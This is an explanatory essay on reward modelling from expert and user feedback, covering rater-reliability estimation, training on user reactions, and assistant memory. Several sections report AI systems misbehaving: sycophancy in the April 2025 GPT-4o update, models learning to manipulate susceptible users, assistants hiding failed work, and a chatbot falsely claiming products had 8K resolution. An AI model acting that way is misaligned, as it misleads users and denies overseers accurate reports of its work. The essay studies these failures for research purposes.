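The best case for recovering knowledge of a learner from preference labels rests on the learner's repeated mistakes rather than the expert's taste. An expert who has judged one system's answers for months rejects some of them because they are wrong. If the same visible mistakes keep appearing in one answer of a pair, a reward model fitted to the expert's choices could learn to give a low score to a new answer with such a mistake before the expert sees it.

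Suppose an attending compares pairs of a resident's draft notes on chest pain, and one draft in each pair omits a diagnosis he should have considered. If she notices the omission in 80% of pairs and otherwise picks at random, she chooses the sounder draft 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to her labels would score the sounder draft higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Raters who notice the omission only 10% of the time would choose the sounder draft 55% of the time, for a gap of 0.2. Pooling her labels equally with those of nine such raters gives a gap of 0.34. Fitting a model to her labels alone therefore preserves a signal about the resident's work that pooling would greatly weaken.

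Another part of the study by Zhang, Liu and August provides some evidence that a model can learn a system's habitual errors. They had Llama 3.3 70B read people's conversations with chatbots and list lasting facts about each person. Three annotators then judged 1,983 of these statements. A common error was generalizing too far, which occurred in 54% of the cases that annotators marked as uncertain. For instance, Llama concluded from one translation request that somebody was learning French. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgments caught 93% of the problematic statements, although about four in ten of the statements it flagged were not problematic. In a trial with 250 statements, the researchers sent the flagged ones back to Llama for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

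This result is encouraging, but the annotators judged one statement at a time and could check it against the conversation, while preference labels come from choices between two answers. The annotators were also crowdworkers instead of experts, and the classifier did not use their identities. The result therefore supports asking people directly whether something is correct more than it supports personalizing a reward model.

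All of these statements also came from one system, and Zhang, Liu and August did not test the classifier on another system's errors. A new system may make mistakes that the expert has never had the chance to reject. Old warning signs can also lose their meaning. Firm notes may have been a sign of error in one resident, but a new resident may write them because he is usually right. Training a system on the expert's reward model can cause the same problem, because the system may learn to mention a second diagnosis in every note without getting better at choosing between the two.

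Whether people prefer answers written with stored facts about them can depend on which system writes the answers, even when the instructions stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers from the same system, one written with stored facts about them and one without. They preferred the answer with stored facts more often when the system was GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%, with the rest ties) or Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answer without stored facts more often (59.5% against 30.7%). A reward model fitted only to judgments of Gemini's answers could learn to give lower scores to answers written with stored facts, even though people preferred those answers more often from the other two systems.

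Developers can retrain the reward model when the system changes, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift toward repeated retraining. It also warns that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. But retraining on an expert's labels requires the expert to study the new system first. An attending knows when a resident is new and watches him closely until she has seen enough of his work. A reward model that receives only the rater, the prompt and the answer can't detect the change, and would keep checking the new resident's notes for the previous resident's faults.

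## Estimating how reliable each rater is

A personalized reward model treats the attending's disagreement with her nine colleagues as a matter of taste. Some older methods assume instead that all the raters are trying to answer the same question, and estimate how often each of them gets it right. This estimate measures rater reliability, meaning how consistently and accurately a rater's judgments track the quality being judged.

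### Scoring raters without an answer key

The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. It requires several raters' labels for the same items, but not the correct labels. For each rater, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible label for each correct label. The table shows which mistakes a rater makes and how often. One physician may rarely miss a heart attack but often mistake heartburn for one, while another does the reverse.

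With the correct labels, anyone could fill in these tables by counting. With the tables, anyone could work out which labels are probably correct. Since both are missing, the method takes a first guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the raters. C_j(t, k), the rate at which rater j gives label k when t is true, is the share of items with true answer t that j labeled k. Each item counts in proportion to the current probability that t is its true answer.
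2. Estimate the answers. For each item, the probability that t is true is proportional to how common t is overall, multiplied by C_j(t, k) for every rater j who labeled the item, where k is the label j gave.

Suppose the attending and two colleagues judge whether each of a resident's diagnoses is right, half of the diagnoses are right, and the three physicians make their mistakes independently. The attending judges correctly 90% of the time and each colleague 60%. On a yes-or-no question, a rater's vote has a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for the attending and 0.41 for each colleague. When both colleagues disagree with the attending, a majority vote sides with them, but her weight exceeds their combined weight by 1.39, so the probability that she is right is sigmoid(1.39), or 80%.

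The 90% and 60% accuracies can be estimated from how often the raters agree. The attending will agree with either colleague on 58% of cases (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the colleagues will agree with each other on only 52%, which indicates that she is the most accurate of the three. Comparing each rater with the majority vote gives first estimates of 82% for her and 76% for each colleague, and with enough cases, repeated rounds of estimation bring these to 90% and 60%. However, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, with every correct answer reversed, would produce exactly the same agreement, so the estimates depend on assuming that the raters do better than chance. Two raters aren't enough, because their disagreements don't show which of them is wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for three or more raters of varying reliability whose agreement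 is modest.

The method can also find specific mistakes. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system labeled each tissue slide several times from different views. A version of the method then identified the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without access to the correct labels.

### Reliability in preference labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to preference labels. The unknown truth is which of two answers is better, or whether they tie. A rater's reliability score is their average accuracy across these three possibilities, so somebody labeling at random would score about 0.33. The 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset averaged 0.646. Most scores below 0.4 belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs, so a low score was more a sign of scarce data than of carelessness.

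Huang and colleagues used the reliability estimates to choose a winner for each pair, and gave pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agreed. The share of MultiPref pairs counted as ties, which were left out of training, rose from 12% to 29%. Llama 3 8B trained on the remaining pairs beat an older GPT-4 model in 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 43.7% when every annotator's vote counted equally. For Qwen 2.5 7B, another open model, the same change lowered its win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

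Better training results don't prove that the scores describe real people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed in the same position as one person, and results still improved in most tests. They also assume that each comparison has a true preference, though they don't mean a single objectively correct answer, so "reliable" means close to a weighted consensus.

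### One number per rater

A simpler approach adds one number, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater i prefers y to y′) = sigmoid(β_i × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

All raters share the same reward r, and β_i determines how closely rater i's choices follow it. If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, a rater with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random.

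The labels alone can't separate β from the scale of r. A rater with β = 2 judging a gap of 1 makes the same choices as a rater with β = 1 judging a gap of 2. If two raters share a reward, their labels determine the ratio of their β values. Suppose the attending picks the better of two notes 88% of the time and a colleague picks it 62% of the time. The log-odds are 2.0 and 0.5, so the attending's β is four times the colleague's, but the values could be 2 and 0.5 or 4 and 1. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove that this shared scale is the only ambiguity in β when judges share one set of scores that are not all equal. They remove it by requiring the β values to multiply to 1.

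If each rater has a separate reward, even the ratio can't be recovered, because inconsistency looks the same as a mild preference. A fully personalized reward model therefore can't also measure reliability from the same labels. Noise that comes from the answers instead of the raters causes a similar problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that doubling every score and its spread doesn't change any predicted choice.

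One solution is to test raters on questions where the reward is already known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this in simulated navigation tasks. They gave each simulated person four known goals, collected five responses for each, and estimated β from those, which worked about as well as using the true values. They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater chooses the worse of two answers that are 2 points apart. The probability of this mistake is 0.12 if β = 1 but 0.0003 if β = 4, so assuming β = 4 would make one slip count as strong evidence that the worse answer was better.

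For the attending and her colleagues, the equivalent would be past cases with verified outcomes. A test set based on agreement is weaker. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labeled videos, anchors the Dawid–Skene method to a trusted subset, but the items in that subset are those with five independent annotations each. It also credits its in-house experts in advance with the equivalent of 50 correct labels, which assumes their expertise instead of measuring it.

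When raters give scores instead of choices, their use of the scale matters too. Raj (2026) fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 PRISM raters in *PEBS*, to convert a shared reward model's output into that rater's scores out of 100. To keep raters with little data from getting extreme values, Raj moved each estimate toward the average. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate, so the estimate moves halfway to the average when V equals τ². Prediction error fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of this gain came from the offsets, which reflect how generous each rater is. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater would score higher stayed at 68.34%, because shifting or stretching all of a rater's scores doesn't change their order.

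### Expertise that varies by question

The attending may judge chest-pain notes well and skin conditions badly, so a single β would misdescribe her. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question and simulated four raters with different specialties. They trained software to control simple simulated bodies, including one that had to walk. When each question went to the rater with the most expertise on it, the walker's average final reward was 890, compared with 259 when raters were assigned at random. But the researchers set each rater's expertise themselves, and they note that it isn't directly visible in real people.

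Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimated reliability from PRISM, with a separate β for each combination of 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics. To fix the scale, they set every group's β on the first topic to 1. Since the groups share a reward, fixing a single value would have been enough. Fixing all 14 assumes that every group is equally reliable on the first topic, and any real difference on that topic would distort comparisons between groups on the other topics. The estimates also describe groups, so they would not identify one unusually careful physician.

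*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes β depend on the answers being compared, treating bias as a property of the response. For example, a label favoring a confidently worded answer could count for less than the same rater's other labels.

### Choosing whom to ask

Even when a developer knows how reliable each rater is, always asking the most reliable one may not be the best choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, tested this with 21 simulated raters, whose β values ran evenly from 0 to 4. The raters compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans, and the system had to learn how much each feature mattered. It asked 100 questions in each of 100 trials. Choosing the rater whose answer would, on average, most improve the system's estimate worked better than always asking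 the rater with the highest β.

A rater's mistakes help show how far apart two options are. A perfect rater always chooses the better restaurant, however small the gap, while an imperfect one makes more mistakes when the two are close. Under the β formula, the information one choice gives about the size of the gap is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. For a gap of 2 points, this is 0.105 for a rater with β = 1 and 0.005 for one with β = 4, so the less reliable rater's choice gives about 20 times as much information about the gap. Barnett and colleagues' system therefore asked the most reliable raters early on, to learn which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much.

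This depends on knowing every β in advance and on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. A physician who has never heard of a drug interaction will miss it however dangerous it is, and asking that physician more often won't reveal the danger. To find out whether a note contains such an error, the hospital should still ask whoever is most likely to notice it.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added the cost of asking and showed how to estimate β from raters' answers to the same comparison. In simulations, a system that chose its rater earned more than one assigned a rater at random. The gains look smaller with real preference data. Liu and colleagues chose both the comparison and the annotator group to learn from, then used the resulting reward models to pick among PRISM answers that people had scored out of 100. With labels collected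 in batches of 50, the picks averaged 69.7, against 68.7 when both the comparison and the group were random. In batches of 100 the averages were 69.8 and 69.3, and choosing only the group did slightly worse than leaving both random.

### Why a rater dissents

The attending's lone vote for the fuller note could have at least three explanations. She may have been careless, she may value different things in a note, or she alone may have seen that the firm note left out a likely diagnosis. Ideally, a reliability method would discount her vote in the first case, keep it as a legitimate preference in the second, and let it overrule the others in the third.

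The Dawid–Skene method can't be trusted to estimate how reliable each rater is, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, and her nine colleagues, each right 60% of the time, all disagree with her. If everyone's errors are independent, she has only a 19% chance of being right. If all nine colleagues judge by the same habit, such as trusting a firm tone, their votes count as only one and her chance is 86%.

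Shared errors can also corrupt the accuracy estimates. Say the ten physicians judge 100 notes. They all judge 70 correctly, but the other 30 leave out an important diagnosis and only the attending notices. Because the other nine always agree with one another, the method treats their judgments as correct and estimates their accuracy at 100% and hers at 70%, when the reverse is true. Collecting more notes of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates look more certain. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that the degree of disagreement in a panel, a common warning sign, is zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

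Showing her the same pair again would help rule out carelessness, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. But she would repeat her answer whether it reflected a firm preference or a correctly spotted error. Asking about taste and accuracy separately, as Coyne recommends, would show whether she is expressing a preference or reporting an error, and a verified outcome would show whether the error is real. If she had been right in 18 of 20 past cases with known outcomes, her record would be unlikely to be luck, since a physician with 60% accuracy would do that well only about four times in 1,000. The test cases would need to include errors that are easy to miss, because she and her colleagues would score alike on obvious ones.

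Freedman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that all raters share the same values and differ only in how well they judge. They warn that if the estimates of β are biased, a system may ask some groups too rarely and miss their perspective. Similarly, a system that scored the attending at 70% would consult her less, and so collect less of the evidence that could correct her score.

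### From the supervisor's reliability to the trainee's

Even a correct β describes the attending, not her resident. It would stay the same if a different resident had written the notes, so it fails the first of the three tests. The usual models require β to be the same for every resident. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) explains that the true ranking of candidates generally can't be recovered from judges' scores alone without some restriction on how judges behave. One such restriction is that a judge makes the same kinds of error with every candidate, which rules out a term for the relationship between a judge and a particular candidate. The attending is probably better at judging this resident than at judging a stranger, because she knows to look for the doubts he leaves out, but a single confusion matrix for her would average her error rates across the two.

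Estimates of rater reliability can help assess a learner once the raters are judging that learner. Xu and colleagues apply the β formula to AI models instead of individual answers to estimate each model's quality and each judge's β together. They caution that β measures agreement with the estimated ranking, not objective correctness. A hospital could similarly ask reviewers whether each diagnosis is right, record which resident made it and for what kind of patient, and measure the reviewers' accuracy on cases with verified outcomes.

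Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and marks 18% of a resident's chest-pain diagnoses as wrong, while another is right 60% of the time and marks 42% as wrong. If the resident's true error rate is e, a reviewer with accuracy a, who is equally good at recognizing right and wrong diagnoses, will mark a share of ea + (1 − e)(1 − a) as wrong. Solving for e gives 10% for both reviewers, so the difference in their accuracy explains the gap between 18% and 42%. The less accurate reviewer would need to check about 26 times as many cases to estimate the error rate equally precisely.

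## Training on a user's reactions over time

Paying reviewers to check each piece of an AI assistant's work is expensive, but its users react to that work for free. They thank it, ask for a rewrite, point out a mistake, repeat the question or give up. Each reaction is to a particular assistant's work on a task the user really had, so months of reactions are somewhat like what an attending sees over months with a resident. Developers have found several ways to train on these reactions.

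### From a reaction to a training signal

Ratings are the easiest reactions to use. A developer can train a reward model to predict which answers will get a thumbs-up, then train the assistant to score well on it. Written messages take more work. The developer can use another model to classify whether each message shows that the user was satisfied, then train the assistant to imitate the answers that satisfied users. Or, if the user complains and the assistant tries again, the developer can pair the two attempts and mark the later one as preferred.

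All of these methods reduce the user's message to a verdict. If a parent writes "that's the adult dose, and she is six", a thumbs-down records that the parent was displeased but not why.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the whole message. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the fact that a language model can often improve an answer once it has read the user's complaint. Training then tries to make the model behave that way before anyone complains. For each exchange, the procedure is:

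1. Take the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. Give the same model x again, this time with o attached as a hint about what the user will say.
3. Without generating a new answer, compute how probable the model finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of the old answer, with the hint and without it.
4. Score each token by the change: A = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it).
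5. Adjust the model so that tokens with a positive A become more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.05 with it. The comma's score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rose only from 0.60 to 0.66, its score is about 0.1 and training barely changes it. The method therefore identifies the part of the answer that the user objected to, without a reward model or preference label. If the user changes the subject, the hint hardly affects the probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

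Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because the users' messages contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. With a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller, and its score on hard math and coding prompts fell slightly. The users had been talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Qwen was trained on complaints about other models' mistakes. Those complaints may be useful for training Qwen, but they don't show how often it makes the same mistakes.

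The method can also adapt a model to one person. One simulated user wanted short, casual answers suitable for a beginner. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match. But the researchers had told the judge to consider only style and complexity, and to ignore whether the answers were correct.

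Kleine Buening and colleagues' theoretical argument has the same limit. Under idealized assumptions about how users write and how models use hints, they show that the score for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalizing term. That reward is high for a wrong answer if the user would be happy with it. The hint also shifts the probabilities whether or not the user is right. After a mistaken objection, a model that gives in too easily would assign a lower probability to its correct answer, and training would then make the concession permanent. They warn that users may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model.

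### Limiting a lesson to where it applies

One message can contain several lessons, some of which apply more widely than others. The attending might write on a resident's note, "You left out pulmonary embolism. I'd put the plan first. Has bed 12 gone home?" Every sound note on that patient should address pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), but a note can be sound without putting the plan first, and the question about bed 12 is unrelated to the note.

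Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built SLIFT, a system that sorts feedback this way. A language model splits the user's message into separate points and compares each one with the original task. A point is a Fix if every fully valid answer to the task must satisfy it, and a Spec if a valid answer may satisfy it but doesn't have to. Anything else, including unrelated requests and remarks too vague to act on, is Null, and the system learns nothing from it.

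SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. The Generalist learns the Fixes through self-distillation, with only the Fixes as the hint. Its loss for each token is

distance from the hinted model + 0.5 × distance from the original model

where distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The added term discourages changes that the Fix didn't call for. The other adapter, the Specialist, sees the task and the Generalist's answer and either outputs KEEP, which leaves the answer alone, or APPLY, with a short instruction for one revision. During training, the Specs help determine which output is right. The attending's preference about plans would therefore affect a later note only if something in the task or the draft made it relevant.

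SLIFT, trained on 15,000 real exchanges, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6% to 86.4% on the instruction-following test and from 44.5% to 47.7% on AlpacaEval. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained another model's Specialist without KEEP examples, which teach it when to leave an answer alone, that model's instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

Li, Pan and colleagues also tested self-distillation on whole messages, and their results conflict with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Qwen3-8B's scores fell to 79.8% on instructions and 41.8% on AlpacaEval. The two teams used different selections of conversations, and Li, Pan and colleagues applied the method through an adapter, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from mixing lessons together.

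SLIFT limits a lesson to certain tasks but doesn't check whether the lesson is true. The model that sorts the feedback receives the task and the user's point, and can judge the point only by its own knowledge. If a user confidently "corrects" a right dose to a wrong one and the model accepts it, the error becomes a Fix and enters the assistant's default behavior for every user.

Real users also give poorer feedback than simulated ones. An AI judge checked whether users' first reactions were relevant to the answer, gave a reason, were specific, and made clear what to change. Of the simulated users' reactions, 97.0% met all four criteria, compared with only 50.4% of the real users'. Experiments with simulated users, including most of those below, may therefore make learning from reactions look easier than it is.

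### A model that trained every night

Most of these experiments involve one or two rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) instead followed small models through 127 simulated runs, some a year long. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on tasks it never practiced.

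In 115 of the runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. It read a request, searched, and bought something. The store then scored the purchase from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the request, and Kongsilp counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. The first experiment compared five arrangements, with five runs of each. One run, in which the model judged itself, crashed early.

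| Who chose the lessons | Basis for the choice | Mean test score on day 14, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The store | True outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody | No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves did well at first. They averaged 55 by day 7, close to the 62 of those trained on true outcomes, but their average fell by about half over the next week. For a full year, Kongsilp ran the version that also received the user's words. Its average peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes scored 61 on day 365. Changing the adapter's design didn't prevent the decline.

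Kongsilp then had a separate small model, fixed during each run, do the judging. It saw the user's request and reaction but not the purchase. With a simulated user who reacted plainly, the shopping model averaged 39.7 after two weeks. Kongsilp next made the user more lifelike, with vague replies and polite ways of giving up, and used a second version of the judge. In one run, a shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, and the failed attempt became a training example. In three of the five runs, the judge accepted failures like this on the first night, and the shopping model's score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

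A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes, while the fifth collapsed after one bad lesson. The four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether that explains the decline, because some earlier runs had learned from even fewer lessons and held their gains for two weeks.

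Across 97 of the WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the day 14 test (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures to learn from. Leaving out the runs judged by true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night is better evidence, because all the models start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed this way, though one learned nothing and ended at 6.

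The model learned a narrow skill, mostly pressing the Buy button. Before training, it completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks. After two weeks of training with true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A few bad lessons may do less harm to a subtler skill or a larger model. Kongsilp tested only models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, used only simulated users, and designed the WebShop user himself. Unlike the models in the other runs, those trained with true outcomes never got to retry a failed task.

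### Sincere thanks for failed work

The WebShop user knew whether the purchase was right. For the last experiment Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. Models of both sizes practiced airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs for each arrangement. The larger model's results were:

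| Basis for choosing lessons | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed | Telecom tasks completed (never practiced) | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| Customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |

The judge correctly recognized that the customers were expressing gratitude, but the model had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. One customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't manage to do so, yet the customer replied in French that this was perfect. Reading reactions better would not have helped, because the customer didn't know anything was wrong.

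Training on true outcomes didn't fully solve the problem either. The model learned mostly from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often, and its scores on other tasks fell. The smaller model did slightly better overall when trained on reactions than when trained on true outcomes. For the larger model, the difference in overall scores could be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each kind. The clearest difference is on airline tasks, where all three of the larger model's runs on true outcomes finished at 35% and its runs on reactions finished at 6%, 0% and 0%.

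In conversations recorded before any training, how well a customer's approval indicated success depended on the task. In retail, the judge found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so approval was evidence of success. Even so, if a model completes only 11% of its tasks, those rates imply that about half of the approving customers had been let down. In airline tasks, approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). This is probably partly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and few people thank an agent for a correct refusal.

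### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who needed correction or qualification, and models can learn it from raters who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

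OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

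The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favor more agreeable answers. The ratings were therefore probably one of several contributors, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates their effect.

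The decision to release the update resembles the attending's nine-to-one defeat. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, felt its behavior was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

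In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints the person who took it, but it won't help if the person never finds out the advice was bad.

### What the user could know

In the customer-service experiment, and probably in many of the conversations behind the GPT-4o ratings, people reacted honestly to what they could see. But a reaction can reflect only what the user could know. If a user can't detect an error in an answer, they will react as if it weren't there, so neither that reaction nor more of the same kind can show whether the answer contains one.

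Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a formula. Their rater doesn't see what happened, only some observations, and values a piece of work at its average worth across the things that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The usual sigmoid then applies to the difference between these believed values:

P(rater prefers o to o′) = sigmoid(β × (believed value of o − believed value of o′))

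Suppose an assistant fails to install some software twice, showing the error message one time and hiding it the other. If a failed installation is worth −1 to the user and a successful one 1, the visible failure is worth −1. A user who sees a log with no error and thinks there is a 70% chance the installation worked values it at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and with β = 1 will prefer the hidden failure 80% of the time. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, standard training on such judgments can produce an assistant that makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both.

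They also describe an exception that they consider unrealistic. If the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, the believed values would be right on average, even if the rater saw none of the work. A user who knows that nine in ten of this assistant's silent logs follow a failure would value a silent log at −0.8, and would prefer it to a visible error only 55% of the time.

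The attending discounts her resident's even tone in the same way, but only because she has checked his charts. A supervisor's knowledge of a learner can make up for not seeing today's outcome if she has seen enough earlier ones.

A patient usually has no such history. Suppose an assistant tells her that the tightness in her chest is indigestion and suggests an antacid. She feels better within the hour and gives the answer a thumbs-up. But angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart, also tends to ease with rest, so she might have felt better and given the same rating even if the assistant was wrong. Her rating is good evidence that the answer was clear and reassuring. A client who asks for help with a will may be in an even worse position, because a flaw in it may come to light only after the client's death.

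The attending who supervised the same advice could look up the patient's blood test the next morning, or hear that the patient had come back in an ambulance. The attending's reaction to the resident's note would then take the outcome into account. Many supervisors don't look, as the San Francisco preceptors admitted, and then their reactions are limited in the same way as the patient's.

Training also improves when users give feedback after seeing the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features for themselves. The true value of a purchase was −1 if it lacked what the customer needed and up to 1, depending on the price, if it was suitable. Buying nothing counted as 0. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases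 fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, when none did. When customers saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot told the customer that no 8K set was available. Chatbots trained this way also did better than those trained on immediate feedback in a study with human participants.

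Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can remove the incentive to mislead even if it is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's advice can't influence it. Teaching the chatbot the right answer does require an accurate simulation. In the shop, a table listed every product's true features. Nobody has such a table for chest pain, so a developer would have to wait for the real result and connect it to advice given days or weeks earlier. The self-distillation formula can use that result as the hint, just as it can use the patient's thanks. But a system that uses only the next message will usually miss the result because it comes later.

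### Users who do see the outcome

Some users can check an answer within seconds. A programmer runs the code, and if it crashes, the error message is a verified outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention such reports among the signals they hope to use. Coding tasks made up 22.6% of the real-user training data that Li, Pan and colleagues analyzed, so these cases are fairly common. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula or directions to a pharmacy can also check the answer by trying it. Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist.

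But running the code checks only part of it. The user in the installation example may well be a programmer and still sees a clean log. A program can also pass all its author's tests but give wrong results on other data, or contain a security hole that nobody notices for a year. A developer who wants to use programmers' reactions should therefore record what the programmers checked. A satisfied user might write "the tests passed" or "looks great, thanks", but reports a result only in the first case.

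Kongsilp also suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say. A shopper may respond politely but buy nothing, and a returned item or canceled booking may reveal a failure that the user couldn't see at the time. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, and he has not tested them over long runs.

Reactions from users who can check the work come closer to the attending's knowledge than preference labels do, because they concern one learner's work and rest on outcomes. However, the training methods use each reaction to change the model without recording how often the model was right. Training can also make earlier evidence about the model out of date. Kongsilp's larger model completed 32% of telecom tasks before a month of practice on airline and retail customers and 10% afterwards, even though every one of its lessons was a real success. A manager who had let it handle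 telecom calls because of its first results would have needed to test it again.

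## What an assistant's memory of a user records, and how it changes the answers

An assistant can also adapt to one person without any training. It keeps notes on the user and adds them to the model's input with the next question. The model stays the same, but its answers may change. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some form of memory. After a year of use, the notes could in principle hold the kind of knowledge an attending has of her resident, depending on what the assistant writes down.

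### From conversation to stored note

A memory system extracts statements from past conversations and stores them. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves some or all of those statements and adds them to the text the model reads before answering.

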